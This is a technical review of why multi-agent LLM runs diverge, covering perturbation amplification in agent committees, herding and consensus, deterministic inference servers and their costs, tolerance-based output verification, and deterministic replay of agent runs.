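The chair had the largest effect of any role in the health scenario. Removing its instruction to bring the arguments together lowered λ, while removing any other role had almost no effect or raised λ. The estimated λ fell in all five scenarios where Shimao and colleagues tested the chair, though the evidence was strongest for health and immigration. One plausible reason is that the chair's summary can carry a small change in one agent's argument to the whole committee.

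Shortening the agents' memory from 15 earlier arguments to 3 lowered λ in all four scenarios tested. Keeping only one argument lowered it in both scenarios where the researchers tried it. This suggests that differences persist partly because agents keep rereading and reusing old arguments. A shorter memory might also make an agent forget a good objection, and the researchers did not measure whether the decisions got better or worse.

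### Growth without amplification

A positive λ doesn't prove that the agents amplified differences, because on a commercial API new random differences can enter in every round. If these had the same average size each round and accumulated without amplification, *D* would grow in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. Fitting a line to the logarithm of that curve over rounds 3 to 20 gives a slope of about 0.05. In the table, only the mixed committee without roles is clearly above this value. The calculation is crude, since it ignores any tendency of the agents to move toward agreement.

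Shimao and colleagues consider the API results weaker evidence of amplification than the results from the deterministic server. That server adds no randomness during a run, so every difference must come from the wording of the scenario.

λ also doesn't measure how far apart the runs end up. If *D* rises from 0.02 to 0.10, it grows fivefold. If it rises from 0.10 to 0.15, it grows by only half, but the runs end further apart. A tester who wants to know whether the outcome is reliable should therefore compare the final decisions as well.

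The experiments also do not prove chaos in the mathematical sense, as the researchers acknowledge. The usual measure of chaos, the Lyapunov exponent, describes the long-run growth of differences that start arbitrarily small. A change in wording cannot be arbitrarily small, and the distance between two sets of preferences cannot exceed √2. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) adds that a growth rate measured over a limited number of steps is only analogous to a Lyapunov exponent. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signs of chaos in the reasoning of single models, so finding chaos in a committee would not show that the interaction caused it.

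The deterministic experiments are further limited by their use of a small model from 2024 and of policy questions, which have no agreed right answer that could make diverging runs converge. A committee that checks an invoice might still converge after the same rewording, because a wrong total is easier to correct than a preference for one health system over another.

### From one token to a different decision

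Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) followed up in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* by changing the model's internal state while it wrote a message. Five Qwen2.5-7B agents again discussed health financing for 20 rounds with greedy decoding. The researchers first checked that they could reproduce each message exactly. They then shifted the activation vector in one late layer at a single token and let the model continue.

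The text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%) where the logit margin was small and in none of the 2,560 trials where it was large, as expected from the margin condition. In a separate test at the same positions, shifts designed to reduce the margin changed the text in 43% of trials, and shifts in the opposite direction changed it in 2.5%.

The 5,120 trials covered only ten token positions, two in each of five messages, with many different shifts at each. The largest shift, which was as big as the internal state, produced 334 of the 604 changes. With shifts of at most 10% of that size, the text changed in 142 of 3,840 trials, or 3.7%. In tests on five other policy scenarios, the text similarly changed in 542 of 3,640 low-margin trials but only 3 of 1,820 high-margin trials. The link between small margins and sensitivity is well supported, but the 11.8% is not an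 estimate of how often text would change on a real server.

The researchers then selected 15 low-margin cases in which the text had changed and let the committee finish its discussion. The wording stayed different in all 15. In four, the agents' preferences or decision also changed, including three with a different final decision. The researchers also continued 16 runs without any shift, and all 16 matched the original exactly. So a different token can change a committee's decision, but 15 selected cases can't show how often this happens.

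The study also can't show that committees are more sensitive than single agents, because it had no matched single agent for comparison. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of a single coding agent could also end in opposite outcomes after differing by one token.

### Groups compared with agents on their own

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested the same prompt change in games with and without a second language model. The prompt presented the same strategic persona in either a plain or a descriptive format. Each game was ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets none.

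GPT-5.2 first played against four simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random and one copied its opponent's last move. Switching the format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 27 percentage points on average. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, the same switch lowered it by 75 points, from 98% to 23%. Interaction also increased the effect by 46 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 29 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it by 9 points for DeepSeek-V3.2.

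This is better evidence of amplification than either committee study because it compares the same change with and without a second model. Three of the four programs never reacted to what GPT-5.2 did, whereas a second agent could respond to a defection by defecting too. The result may still not apply to trivial edits, because a persona description that changes cooperation by 75 points may contain hints that the plain version lacks, even if the two were meant to be equivalent.

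Feedback can also make a large group unpredictable even when its members are predictable on average. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by asking agents to recommend songs from a list of 48 based on titles and lyrics. For each model, 1,440 agents chose independently, and 16 separate groups of 720 agents could see how many recommendations each song had already received.

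When the agents chose independently, random halves of the group gave each song almost the same share of the recommendations, but the shares differed much more between groups when the agents could see the counts. When the songs were also listed in order of popularity, for all 13 models the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the independent choices did. This resembles the urn, in which the first few draws largely decide the result.

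More capable models were less susceptible. Models without a reasoning mode were nearly twice as unpredictable as reasoning models. When the songs were ordered by popularity, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more predictable than the people in an earlier, similar experiment. The committee experiments with Qwen2.5-7B may therefore overstate the problem for current models, though choosing songs is a very different task from debating policy.

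*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) included the control that the first committee study lacked. Three copies of a model either debated a question or reconsidered it for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. The researchers tested three models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. Among groups that disagreed at the start, 94 to 99% of those that debated were unanimous after 12 rounds, compared with about 36% of those whose members reconsidered alone.

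Unanimity after a debate is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Batra and colleagues convert the three agents into an equivalent number of independent voters:

*n_eff* = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. The group counts as three voters if the agents make mistakes independently (ρ = 0) and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). After 12 rounds, the debating groups counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, and the groups that reconsidered alone counted as 1.70 to 2.10. In the three-round debates, unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than without communication, while accuracy was at best about one percentage point higher than in a vote before the debate.

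Unanimity is also weak evidence that the next run will reach the same answer. When groups started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, they adopted the initial majority's answer in 73 to 83% of cases. If random sampling gives answer A a two-to-one lead in one run and answer B the same lead in the next, the first debate will probably end unanimously for A and the second for B. A tester who sees only one of these runs may think the question is settled.

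Amplifying small differences can even produce agreement between agents. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, studied groups of 50 to 150 agents that had to settle on a shared word by talking in pairs. They report that groups reached a consensus with all three models tested, although some runs had not finished when the simulation stopped. Their analysis of two competing words shows that, if agents recognise known words reliably enough, an even split is unstable and a small lead grows until one word takes over. No word is better than any other in this game, so the winner depends on chance.

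### Voting, checking and repeated team runs

Voting at every step can stop errors from accumulating. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves. For each move, the system generated at least three answers and kept sampling until one had enough votes.

Suppose each vote is wrong 1% of the time, errors are independent, and the first move to get three votes wins. Even if all the wrong votes go to the same move, a wrong move wins only about once in 100,000 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one error is about 1%, whereas without voting an error would be almost certain.

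This works because each move has one right answer and the voters don't influence one another. If only the winning move goes into the next prompt, the losing answers can't affect later steps either. In the policy committees, old arguments stayed in the agents' prompts and there was no correct answer to return to.

Repeated runs of coding teams also suggest that results vary more when the agents are free to organise their own work. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) compares 54 pairs of results, each from two sessions with identical prompts and the same model. On a task that allowed this freedom, 13 of 27 pairs differed significantly. Results were more repeatable where the task fixed how the agents coordinated, for example by passing work along a chain. The comparison uses the average number of messages per run, so a difference doesn't necessarily mean that the code was worse.

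Some multi-agent systems produce more consistent results. The pass rate of Khurana's data-processing system had a standard deviation of only 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points, depending on the model. *Emergence World* (2026) reports that, in simulated towns of ten agents, the numbers varied between runs but the group's general behaviour stayed the same.

Variation can also spread through a system with no feedback. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) presents a chain of agents for identifying rare diseases. An agent called the Diagnostician ranks the possible diseases, then other agents check and explain the result. In each test, the researchers removed one of the later agents and reran the system on 624 patients. The later agents can't affect the ranking, but the Diagnostician ran again each time at a temperature of 0.3, and the ranking's accuracy changed by as much as 2.4 points.

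Taken at face value, that change would have suggested that the agent writing the explanation was making the diagnoses worse. In the comparison without the checking agent, the result changed for 57 patients, and the Diagnostician's scores had changed for all of them. A developer can avoid this mistake by saving the Diagnostician's rankings and reusing them in every comparison.

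## Inference servers that return identical outputs: methods, guarantees and costs

A team that runs its own inference server can remove the differences that load causes in its agents' replies. Keeping other users off the server doesn't remove them all, because the agents' own requests share batches. If one agent's database query takes slightly longer than in an earlier run, that agent's next request may join a different batch, and the order in which the server adds numbers may change for every agent in that batch.

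Processing one request at a time would solve the problem, but it would make the server much slower. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to batch requests and still get the same logits or the same tokens every time.

### Kernels with one order of addition

A batch-invariant kernel adds up a request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines wrote such kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

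For normalisation, the kernel gives each token's whole list of numbers to one core. Some cores are then idle when the batch is small, but a small batch finishes quickly anyway. For matrix multiplication, the kernel uses one tile size and one hardware instruction for all batches and never uses split-K.

Attention is harder because processing long texts is too slow without split-KV. Thinking Machines fixes the size of the parts into which split-KV divides a text, instead of their number. With parts of 256 tokens, the boundaries always fall after tokens 256, 512 and 768. Fixing the number of parts wouldn't give a fixed order, because their size would vary. With four equal parts, for example, each would contain 250 tokens if the server processed token 1,000 by itself, but 300 if it processed the same token in a chunk that ends at token 1,200.

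The server must also avoid cutting a prompt in the middle of a part. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how SGLang, an open-source inference server, does this. Suppose two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive together, the server processes up to 8,192 tokens at once, and attention uses parts of 2,048 tokens. Normally, the server would take the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, cutting it 144 tokens into its second part. A shorter first prompt would move the cut. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts prompts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens.

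Random sampling also has to change, because the usual sampling function can give different results in different batches. SGLang adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. When these random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, each token is picked with exactly its softmax probability. SGLang calculates the numbers from the request's own seed, so other requests in the batch don't affect them.

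A batch-invariant server can still use more than one kernel for an operation. DeepSeek-V4 has two kernels for attention, according to Qin and colleagues. One processes each text on a single core, and the other spreads it over several cores when the GPU has idle ones. Both add the numbers in the same order.

Bao and colleagues found batch dependence in kernels written by AI agents and built a tool that rejects batch-dependent kernels during development. The tool checks the code for settings that depend on the batch size, then runs the kernel in several batches and compares the results bit by bit. With the tool, the share of batch-invariant kernels rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept about 92% of their average speed advantage.

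### Generating tokens quickly and checking them afterwards

LLM-42, by Gond and colleagues, uses the ordinary fast kernels and corrects the few tokens that come out differently. It relies on position invariance, which means that with most ordinary kernels, if the batch size is fixed, the same input always gives the same result, whatever its position in the batch.

The server first processes the prompt without mixing it with other prompts, which gives a reliable first token. It then generates a few more tokens in ordinary batches and holds them back from the user. Next, it runs these tokens through the model again in a block of fixed size, adding dummy tokens if there are too few. This check takes much less time per token than generating the text, because the model can process all the block's tokens at once.

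Suppose the reliable token is "The" and the server has generated "refund", "is" and "approved" after it. If the check produces the same three tokens, the server releases them and a fourth token from the check. If the check produces "was" instead of "is", the server releases "refund was", discards "approved" and continues from "was". Every check adds at least one token to the reply. The server also replaces the stored keys and values with those from the check, since small differences in them could affect later tokens.

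Checking large blocks takes less work per token but wastes more work after a mismatch. When Gond and colleagues ran 4,096 chat requests on Llama-3.1-8B, the server regenerated 6.8% of tokens with blocks of 32 tokens and 46.4% with blocks of 256. They reduced both the checking work and the regeneration by checking small blocks from several requests together. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

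A developer can switch the check on for individual requests, so a test suite can share a server with customers who don't need it. However, LLM-42 can't reuse stored keys and values from one turn to the next, so if an agent makes 30 tool calls, the server has to process its whole history again after each one.

MarginGate, by Chu and colleagues, runs checks only when the logit margin is small. Its threshold comes from measurements, so its guarantee depends on whether those measurements cover the largest shifts that occur in use.

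### Padding every batch to the same size

CoRun also relies on position invariance, but it fixes the batch size in advance and never has to correct a token. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets the size to 256 requests. If only 200 agents are waiting for their next token, the server fills the other 56 places with dummy tokens. It processes each prompt alone, because padding all prompts to the length of the longest would waste too much computation. It also turns off split-KV while generating replies and ties each random number to a request instead of a place in the batch.

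Zhao and colleagues tested three large models by running 32 prompts one at a time and then in a batch of 32. All the tokens matched, but the replies were at most eight tokens long. At the rates that Chu and colleagues measured, an ordinary server would have changed only about one to three of those 256 tokens, so the matching text is weak evidence. The log probabilities of the chosen tokens also matched exactly. This is stronger evidence because a small shift in the logits usually changes a token's log probability even when the token stays the same.

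CoRun generated 15 to 324% more tokens per second than the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another open-source server. CoRun does best when most of the 256 places are in use. With a single active request, it became slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode once the padded size exceeded 64. A test suite that runs hundreds of agents in parallel could fill the places, though agents waiting for a tool would leave some empty.

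Processing prompts one by one also creates a queue. In a test with 256 requests arriving at once, CoRun spent the first 30 seconds processing prompts before it began generating replies.

Zhao and colleagues found LLM-42 slower than both CoRun and vLLM's batch-invariant mode when every request had to be deterministic. In their tests, LLM-42 rejected 18% of its tokens with Qwen3-8B and 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In Gond and colleagues' own tests with Llama-3.1-8B, LLM-42 beat SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and had to regenerate at most 11% of tokens. Both sets of results can be right because the models and servers differ, but a mixture-of-experts model will probably need more corrections than Gond and colleagues report.

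### A formal definition and a proof

Batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee identical logits if another part of the server gives them different input. Qin and colleagues therefore define determinism for the whole server. Let *W* be the configuration, which includes the model's parameters, the number format, the software and the hardware. For one request, list the outputs in order as

*V* = ((*ℓ_1*, *y_1*), (*ℓ_2*, *y_2*), …)

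where *ℓ_i* is the complete set of logits at step *i* and *y_i* is the chosen token. The list leaves out the other requests, the place in the batch and the time at which each token appeared.

Now take any two requests, in any two executions with the same *W*. Let *p_1* and *p_2* be their prompts, *s_1* and *s_2* their initial sampler states, and *V_1* and *V_2* their output lists. The server is deterministic if

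*p_1* = *p_2* and *s_1* = *s_2* ⟹ *V_1* ⪯ *V_2* or *V_2* ⪯ *V_1*

The symbol ⪯ means "is the beginning of". If one execution stops after 50 tokens and the other after 80, the first 50 entries must match bit for bit. The definition doesn't require the server to finish a request, or even to start it.

Qin and colleagues built Vosti to meet this definition. It chooses its kernels when it starts and never changes them in response to load. It reuses stored keys and values only after checking that the earlier text matches token by token.

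The proof uses a program called Verus to check the code that schedules requests and manages the cache. The central claim is that every stored key and value equals the one the model would compute from scratch for the same text. This holds when the server starts because the cache is empty. If it holds before a step, the server reads correct values during that step and stores correct new ones, so it also holds afterwards. The logits therefore depend only on the configuration and the request's own text.

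This argument assumes that each kernel gives the same result for a request in any batch. A separate analyser proves this by comparing two runs of the same code. For matrix multiplication, it shows that a token's row goes through the same additions in the same order whether it is alone or among many others.

The proof relies on unverified assumptions, including that the compiler, the GPU and the translation between the two parts work correctly. It also assumes that attention never involves infinite or undefined numbers, which Vosti doesn't check while running. Tests have supported the guarantee so far, with all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models matching exactly. But Vosti runs on only one GPU and doesn't support mixtures of experts, which rules out many of the largest models.

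### Testing the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang

In September 2026, Qin and colleagues tested whether the deterministic modes of vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 met their definition. They ran Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-4B in BF16 on an Nvidia H200 and compared complete sets of logits in four situations.

The tests processed prompts alone and in batches, whole and in chunks, and with and without stored results from an earlier request. They also compared logits from generating a reply one token at a time (decode) with logits from processing the same text all at once (prefill).

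On Llama3.1-8B, three of the four deterministic configurations matched in every comparison. The fourth was SGLang with attention kernels written in the language Triton. It matched in all the batch and chunk tests and in 13 of 14 comparisons with stored results, but in only 3 of 384 comparisons between prefill and decode.

On Gemma3-4B, all four had mismatches in every situation. The table shows how many comparisons matched exactly. FA3 stands for FlashAttention 3, a widely used set of attention kernels.

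| Server and mode | Batches (of 296) | Chunks (of 90) | Prefill and decode (of 384) | Cache reuse (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, default | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
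| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

Qin and colleagues found the causes of some of the mismatches. With FA3, both servers use the length of the longest text in the batch to determine whether attention needs to be limited to nearby tokens. This also changes how the kernel divides its work, so one long request can change the logits of a short one. SGLang's Triton kernels use different methods for prefill and decode, so the two stages give different results even when the work is divided into a fixed number of parts.

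The counts don't show how often mismatches occur in ordinary use, because the prompts were random tokens and the researchers chose lengths near the points where a server might change its behaviour. They also say that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug, since a mode may guarantee only batch invariance.

Agreement between prefill and decode matters more for agents than for single questions, because an agent's generated message becomes part of its next prompt. The server reuses the keys and values from generating the message if they are still in its cache, and recomputes them by prefill if it has deleted them to make room. When the two methods give different numbers, the agent's next reply can depend on how full the cache was.

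### Different logits but the same text

In these tests, a difference of one bit in one logit can be a mismatch. Greedy decoding chooses a different token only when a shift in the logits overcomes the top token's margin, so every logit in a reply could differ slightly without changing the text.

Comparing texts is therefore a weaker test of a server than comparing logits. When SGLang's deterministic mode came out in September 2025, LMSYS ran several sets of prompts 50 times each with Qwen3-8B and counted the different replies. The default mode produced as many as 18 different replies to a prompt, while the deterministic mode produced only one, even with Triton kernels. Qin and colleagues later found mismatches with Triton kernels, but this doesn't contradict the LMSYS result, because they used other models and a newer version of SGLang, and looked for differences that do not always change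 the text.

Matching replies may be enough for a tester who only needs the same text again. But the same shift in the logits could change the token chosen on another prompt, where the top two tokens have closer logits.

### What determinism costs

Published estimates of the slowdown range from about 1.25 times to almost 4 times the usual running time. Some papers report extra time and others report lost throughput, so their figures can't be compared directly. If throughput falls by a share *x*, the same work takes 1 / (1 − *x*) times as long, so a 74% loss means about 3.8 times as long. The table gives the main results as multiples of the usual running time.

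| Test | Model and hardware | Work | Time compared with default mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, modified vLLM | Qwen3-8B, one unnamed GPU | 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens | 1.6 times |
| LMSYS, SGLang | Qwen3-8B, one H200 | 256 requests | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| Gond and colleagues, SGLang | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 | 4,096 requests | 1.3 to 1.6 times |
| Gond and colleagues, SGLang | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 | 11 requests at once | 2.2 times |
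| Zhao and colleagues, vLLM | Three large models, unnamed GPUs | 300 requests per workload | Up to 3.8 times |

Thinking Machines measured 26 seconds for the default mode and 42 seconds for its deterministic version. An earlier deterministic version with a slower attention kernel took 55 seconds, so part of the slowdown came from unfinished engineering rather than determinism.

Batch size explains much of the remaining variation in throughput loss. Splitting sums speeds up small batches most, and batch-invariant kernels usually don't do it. Gond and colleagues started with ten ordinary requests and added one that had to be deterministic. SGLang then had to use its slower kernels for all eleven, and throughput was about 56% lower than with eleven ordinary requests (415 tokens per second instead of 931). LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second because it checked only the deterministic request.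 With thousands of requests to process, SGLang's throughput loss was 24 to 36%.

Deterministic mode can increase waiting times more than processing times. In Gond and colleagues' test at 18 requests per second, the median request took 2.8 seconds in the default mode and 10.6 seconds in the deterministic mode. The slower kernels presumably couldn't keep up with new requests, so a queue formed.

Measurements of the same kernel also disagree. Thinking Machines reports that its matrix multiplication is about 20% slower than Nvidia's library, while Gond and colleagues measured a 63% gap at peak speed on their H100, using a matrix from Llama-3.1-8B. The two highest figures in the table come from papers that propose an alternative to batch-invariant kernels, and the SGLang figure of 1.2 to 1.6 comes from the team that announced its deterministic mode. Each side may have chosen workloads that suit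 its own system.

When serving four requests at a time on an H200, Vosti generated tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Qin and colleagues also simulated four agents that each took six turns over a long shared document. Vosti finished these sessions 1.1 to 2.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode or either server's default mode. Vosti also processes prompts more slowly than both servers, but this had little effect on the session times because generating replies took over 90% of Vosti's time.

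A 1.6-fold increase in running time may be acceptable for a test suite that runs overnight, but on a customer-facing service the same slowdown means buying more GPUs. LMSYS recommended SGLang's deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

### Other hardware, versions and providers

All these guarantees apply to one fixed configuration, so they don't cover a change of GPU type, number format, compiler, software version or model version. A team should record the whole configuration with each stored result and create new reference results after an upgrade.

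The number of GPUs also matters when a server splits sums among them. Zhang and colleagues, who measured this effect, solved it by always adding in the same tree. To add eight numbers, their method computes

((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + ((5 + 6) + (7 + 8))

where the digits stand for the first number, the second and so on. A single GPU follows the whole tree. With two GPUs, each computes one half, and with four, each computes one of the innermost pairs. The rounding happens at the same points every time, so the result is the same.

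Determinism is easier with a fixed number of GPUs, but the subtotals must still be combined in a fixed order. When SGLang's deterministic mode came out, it worked with one or two GPUs but not with more. Two subtotals give the same sum in either order, even with rounding, but the rounded sum of three or more can change with how they are grouped.

vLLM has extended batch invariance to more hardware. According to an earlier version of *Batch Invariance*, a page in vLLM's documentation, the feature required recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs such as the H100. By June 2026, it also worked on older Nvidia models and some AMD and Intel processors. On Ascend processors, it needs a separate library.

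A setup may not work even if it is officially supported. A developer's blog post, monishver11's *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes one of vLLM's own tests that failed intermittently on Nvidia's L4 GPUs with batch invariance switched on, though it passed on other hardware. Yang, In and Zhang (2025) found in a student report, *Batch-invariance*, that none of the small models they tried were batch-invariant under vLLM's first implementation. Both reports are minor, and vLLM may have since fixed the faults, but they are a good reason to compare outputs on one's own machines.

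Teams that rent a model through an API usually can't choose the server's kernels or batch size, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't promise identical replies. DeepSeek uses batch-invariant kernels to make DeepSeek-V4's training reproducible and easier to debug, but that is not a promise of identical replies to API customers. These methods are therefore mainly for teams that run open models on servers they control.

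### Checking replies within a tolerance

If a provider and a tester use different hardware, the tester can't expect identical replies but can check whether the differences are small enough to come from rounding. Karvonen and colleagues designed DiFR for this purpose. It compares the provider's reply with what a trusted copy of the model would have chosen from the same seed.

The provider generates a reply by adding seeded random numbers to the logits, as SGLang does. The trusted copy always reads the provider's text, so one different token doesn't throw off the comparison for the rest of the reply. The score for a position is

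δ = (*z_v* + *T* *g_v*) − (*z_c* + *T* *g_c*)

Here *v* is the token the tester's copy would generate, *c* is the provider's token, *z* is the tester's logit, *g* is the random number for that token, and *T* is the temperature. If the two tokens are the same, δ is 0.

Suppose tokens A and B have logits of 2.0 and 1.9 on the tester's copy, the temperature is 1, and the random numbers are 0.30 and 0.38. The totals are 2.30 and 2.28, so the tester's copy would choose A. On the provider's hardware, A's logit is 1.97, so its total is 2.27, below B's 2.28, and the provider's copy chooses B. The score δ is 2.30 − 2.28 = 0.02, a difference that rounding could easily cause. A provider that used the wrong seed would often choose tokens with a much larger δ.

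A single token is rarely enough to show a difference, so the tester limits extreme scores and averages over many tokens. The tester sets the threshold by first measuring this average on setups that everyone accepts, such as the same model on two types of GPU. An average higher than any of these setups would produce suggests a real difference.

With Llama 3.1 8B, DiFR could detect within 300 tokens that a provider had compressed the model to four bits per parameter. Smaller changes took more tokens to detect, because a slightly altered model still produces the same token as the original more than 95% of the time. Detecting that keys and values were stored in an 8-bit format typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

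The threshold depends on which differences the tester accepts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, running the model in a different program produced differences about as large as storing keys and values in 8 bits, so a threshold loose enough to accept the other program would also miss the 8-bit change. Karvonen and colleagues left the other program out of their main comparison and say that users have to decide which differences are harmless.

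Another version of DiFR compares compressed records of the model's activations and can detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens. It doesn't need a shared seed, but the provider has to save the records and send them with the reply. It can't show that the provider sampled the tokens correctly.

The version that compares tokens needs much less cooperation. At temperature 0 there are no random numbers to share, so a tester can send ordinary requests to any provider of an open model and check the replies. Karvonen and colleagues did this with several providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Such a check could be useful for agents. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' tool-calling behaviour was only 61 to 72% similar to a reference version's. An agent could fail a test on one company's service and pass it on another's, although both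 companies say they run the same model.

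## Replaying a whole multi-agent run and what the replay shows

On a server with deterministic inference, an agent that receives the same prompt and seed always gives the same reply. Two runs of a multi-agent system can still differ because the program around the models may send them different prompts.

### What still varies

Agents that work in parallel can finish in a different order each time. Suppose the refund agent receives the billing agent's message first in one run and the shipping agent's message first in the next. It gets the same facts in both runs but a different sequence of tokens.

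The number of possible orders grows quickly. Suppose three agents each send four messages to a shared conversation. Twelve messages have 12! possible orders, but each agent's own messages stay in sequence, so only one of the 4! = 24 orders of that agent's messages can occur. The number of ways to interleave them is

12! / (4!)^3 = 479,001,600 / 13,824 = 34,650

Real systems often allow fewer orders, because an agent may have to wait for an answer before writing its next message. The count also treats the twelve messages as fixed, but an early change of order can alter everything the agents write later.

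Tool results can also change between runs, as when somebody edits a web page or a database. With a time limit, a small delay can change whether the agent gets a result at all. If the limit is 30 seconds and a lookup takes 29 seconds in one run and 31 in the next, the agent in the second run gets an error message and may retry.

The surrounding program may also make random choices. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three agents with assigned identities talk for hundreds of rounds without a set topic, and the program randomised their speaking order. The researchers converted each ten-round stretch of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how much these lists differed between runs, on a scale where identical runs would score 0.

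At temperature 0, the score was 0.45 for Phi-4 and 0.27 for GPT-4-mini, so the runs still differed under greedy decoding. They probably differed in more than wording, because wording has little effect on the score. At temperature 2, the agents used more than 20 times as many different words, yet the scores fell to 0.02 and 0.04.

The speaking order may explain part of this. Three agents can speak in six orders, so ten rounds allow about 60 million sequences if the program draws a new order each round. A name drawn at random for each run would have a similar effect, because it would be in the agent's prompt from the start. Load-dependent rounding could also have contributed. The scores alone can't show how much each cause mattered, but a tester could find out by repeating the runs with the names and speaking order held fixed.

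### Controlling the clock, the environment and the schedule

A virtual clock is a number that the test program keeps in place of the real time. It moves forward by a set amount for each action, however long the action takes. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test whether agents respect the limits on temporary items such as download links. An agent has to use each link before it expires and copy it without changing a character.

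In one of the 33 tasks, three links expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. An agent that follows the links in order of expiry starts its downloads at 0, 8 and 16 seconds and gets all three files. An agent that works in reverse order reaches the 10-second link at 16 seconds, after it has expired. With a real clock, a slow network could make the first agent fail too. The virtual clock removes that risk, so the verdict depends on the agent's choices.

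The environment also needs a seed. In ContractBench, one seed determines everything random about a task, including the order of the files, the characters in access codes and small variations in timing. The same task template and seed always produce the same task. A program checks the log of the agent's requests, so grading doesn't require a model.

To compare runs, Wang and colleagues store a trace hash for each one. A hash is a short code computed from a long record, and with their SHA-256 method, changing one character of the record almost certainly changes the hash. Matching hashes therefore show that two records are the same, even if each is 100,000 tokens long. A mismatch doesn't show where the records differ, but a tester who stores a hash after every step can find the first step where they differ. The record must leave out real timestamps, which would prevent the hashes from ever matching.

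These measures did not make every result repeatable. Wang and colleagues ran many models up to three times on each task at temperature 0, and the runs agreed for 86.6% of 733 model-task pairs. They call these pairs "perfectly deterministic", but they report results as success rates, so the runs may have agreed only on pass/fail verdicts.

The average also includes DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, whose verdicts were consistent because they failed every run of every task. Consistency varied widely among the models that could do some of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had mixed verdicts on one of the 33 tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had them on 15.

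Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to the agents' strategies under time pressure, since the environment was fixed. That is plausible, but many of the models ran on providers' servers, where load can change the logits. Each run was also limited to 600 seconds of real time, so a slow provider could still cause a failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the virtual clock makes the tests less realistic and advise developers to test under real timing as well.

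ContractBench tests one agent at a time, so it does not need to order messages between agents. A multi-agent test needs a scheduler to do this. The agents can still work in parallel, but the scheduler holds their finished messages and delivers them in a fixed order, such as by virtual time and then by agent name. The refund agent then always gets the billing agent's message before the shipping agent's, even if the shipping agent finished first. To reproduce a run from a live system, the scheduler would instead follow the order that system recorded.

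### Recording and replaying responses

A tester can't set a seed for a live website or a provider's servers, but a program can record the original run. It saves every request to a model, tool, clock or random number generator, with the response and the order in which messages arrived. In a replay, the agents' code runs again, and the program answers each request from the recording.

Replay is exact even when the provider doesn't offer deterministic inference, because the replay never calls the model. It also can't pay a customer twice, because no request reaches the payment system.

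Huo and colleagues say that developers who want to reproduce a failure must control, replay or at least log the random elements of a run, and that current test frameworks give them little help. Monitoring tools already capture model calls and tool results, but usually outside the test suite. Their logs may also be too incomplete to replay. If a log shortens a long tool result, for example, the replayed agent's next prompt will differ from the original, and the log will have no response for it.

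The same thing happens when a developer changes the code. Suppose a refund agent writes "40,00 euros", the parser reads this as 4,000, and the payment tool sends the customer 4,000 euros. The error recurs in every replay, so the developer can trace it to the parser and fix it. In the next replay, the program asks the payment tool for a refund of 40 euros, but the recording contains only the response to a request for 4,000.

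The replay shows that the repaired parser handles this message correctly, but not what the payment tool and the agents would have done next. If the replay program returned the recorded response anyway, the agent would receive confirmation of a payment it hadn't requested. A well-designed replay program therefore stops at the first request that doesn't match the recording and reports it. The developer can then continue with a live model and a simulated payment tool, but everything after that point is a new run.

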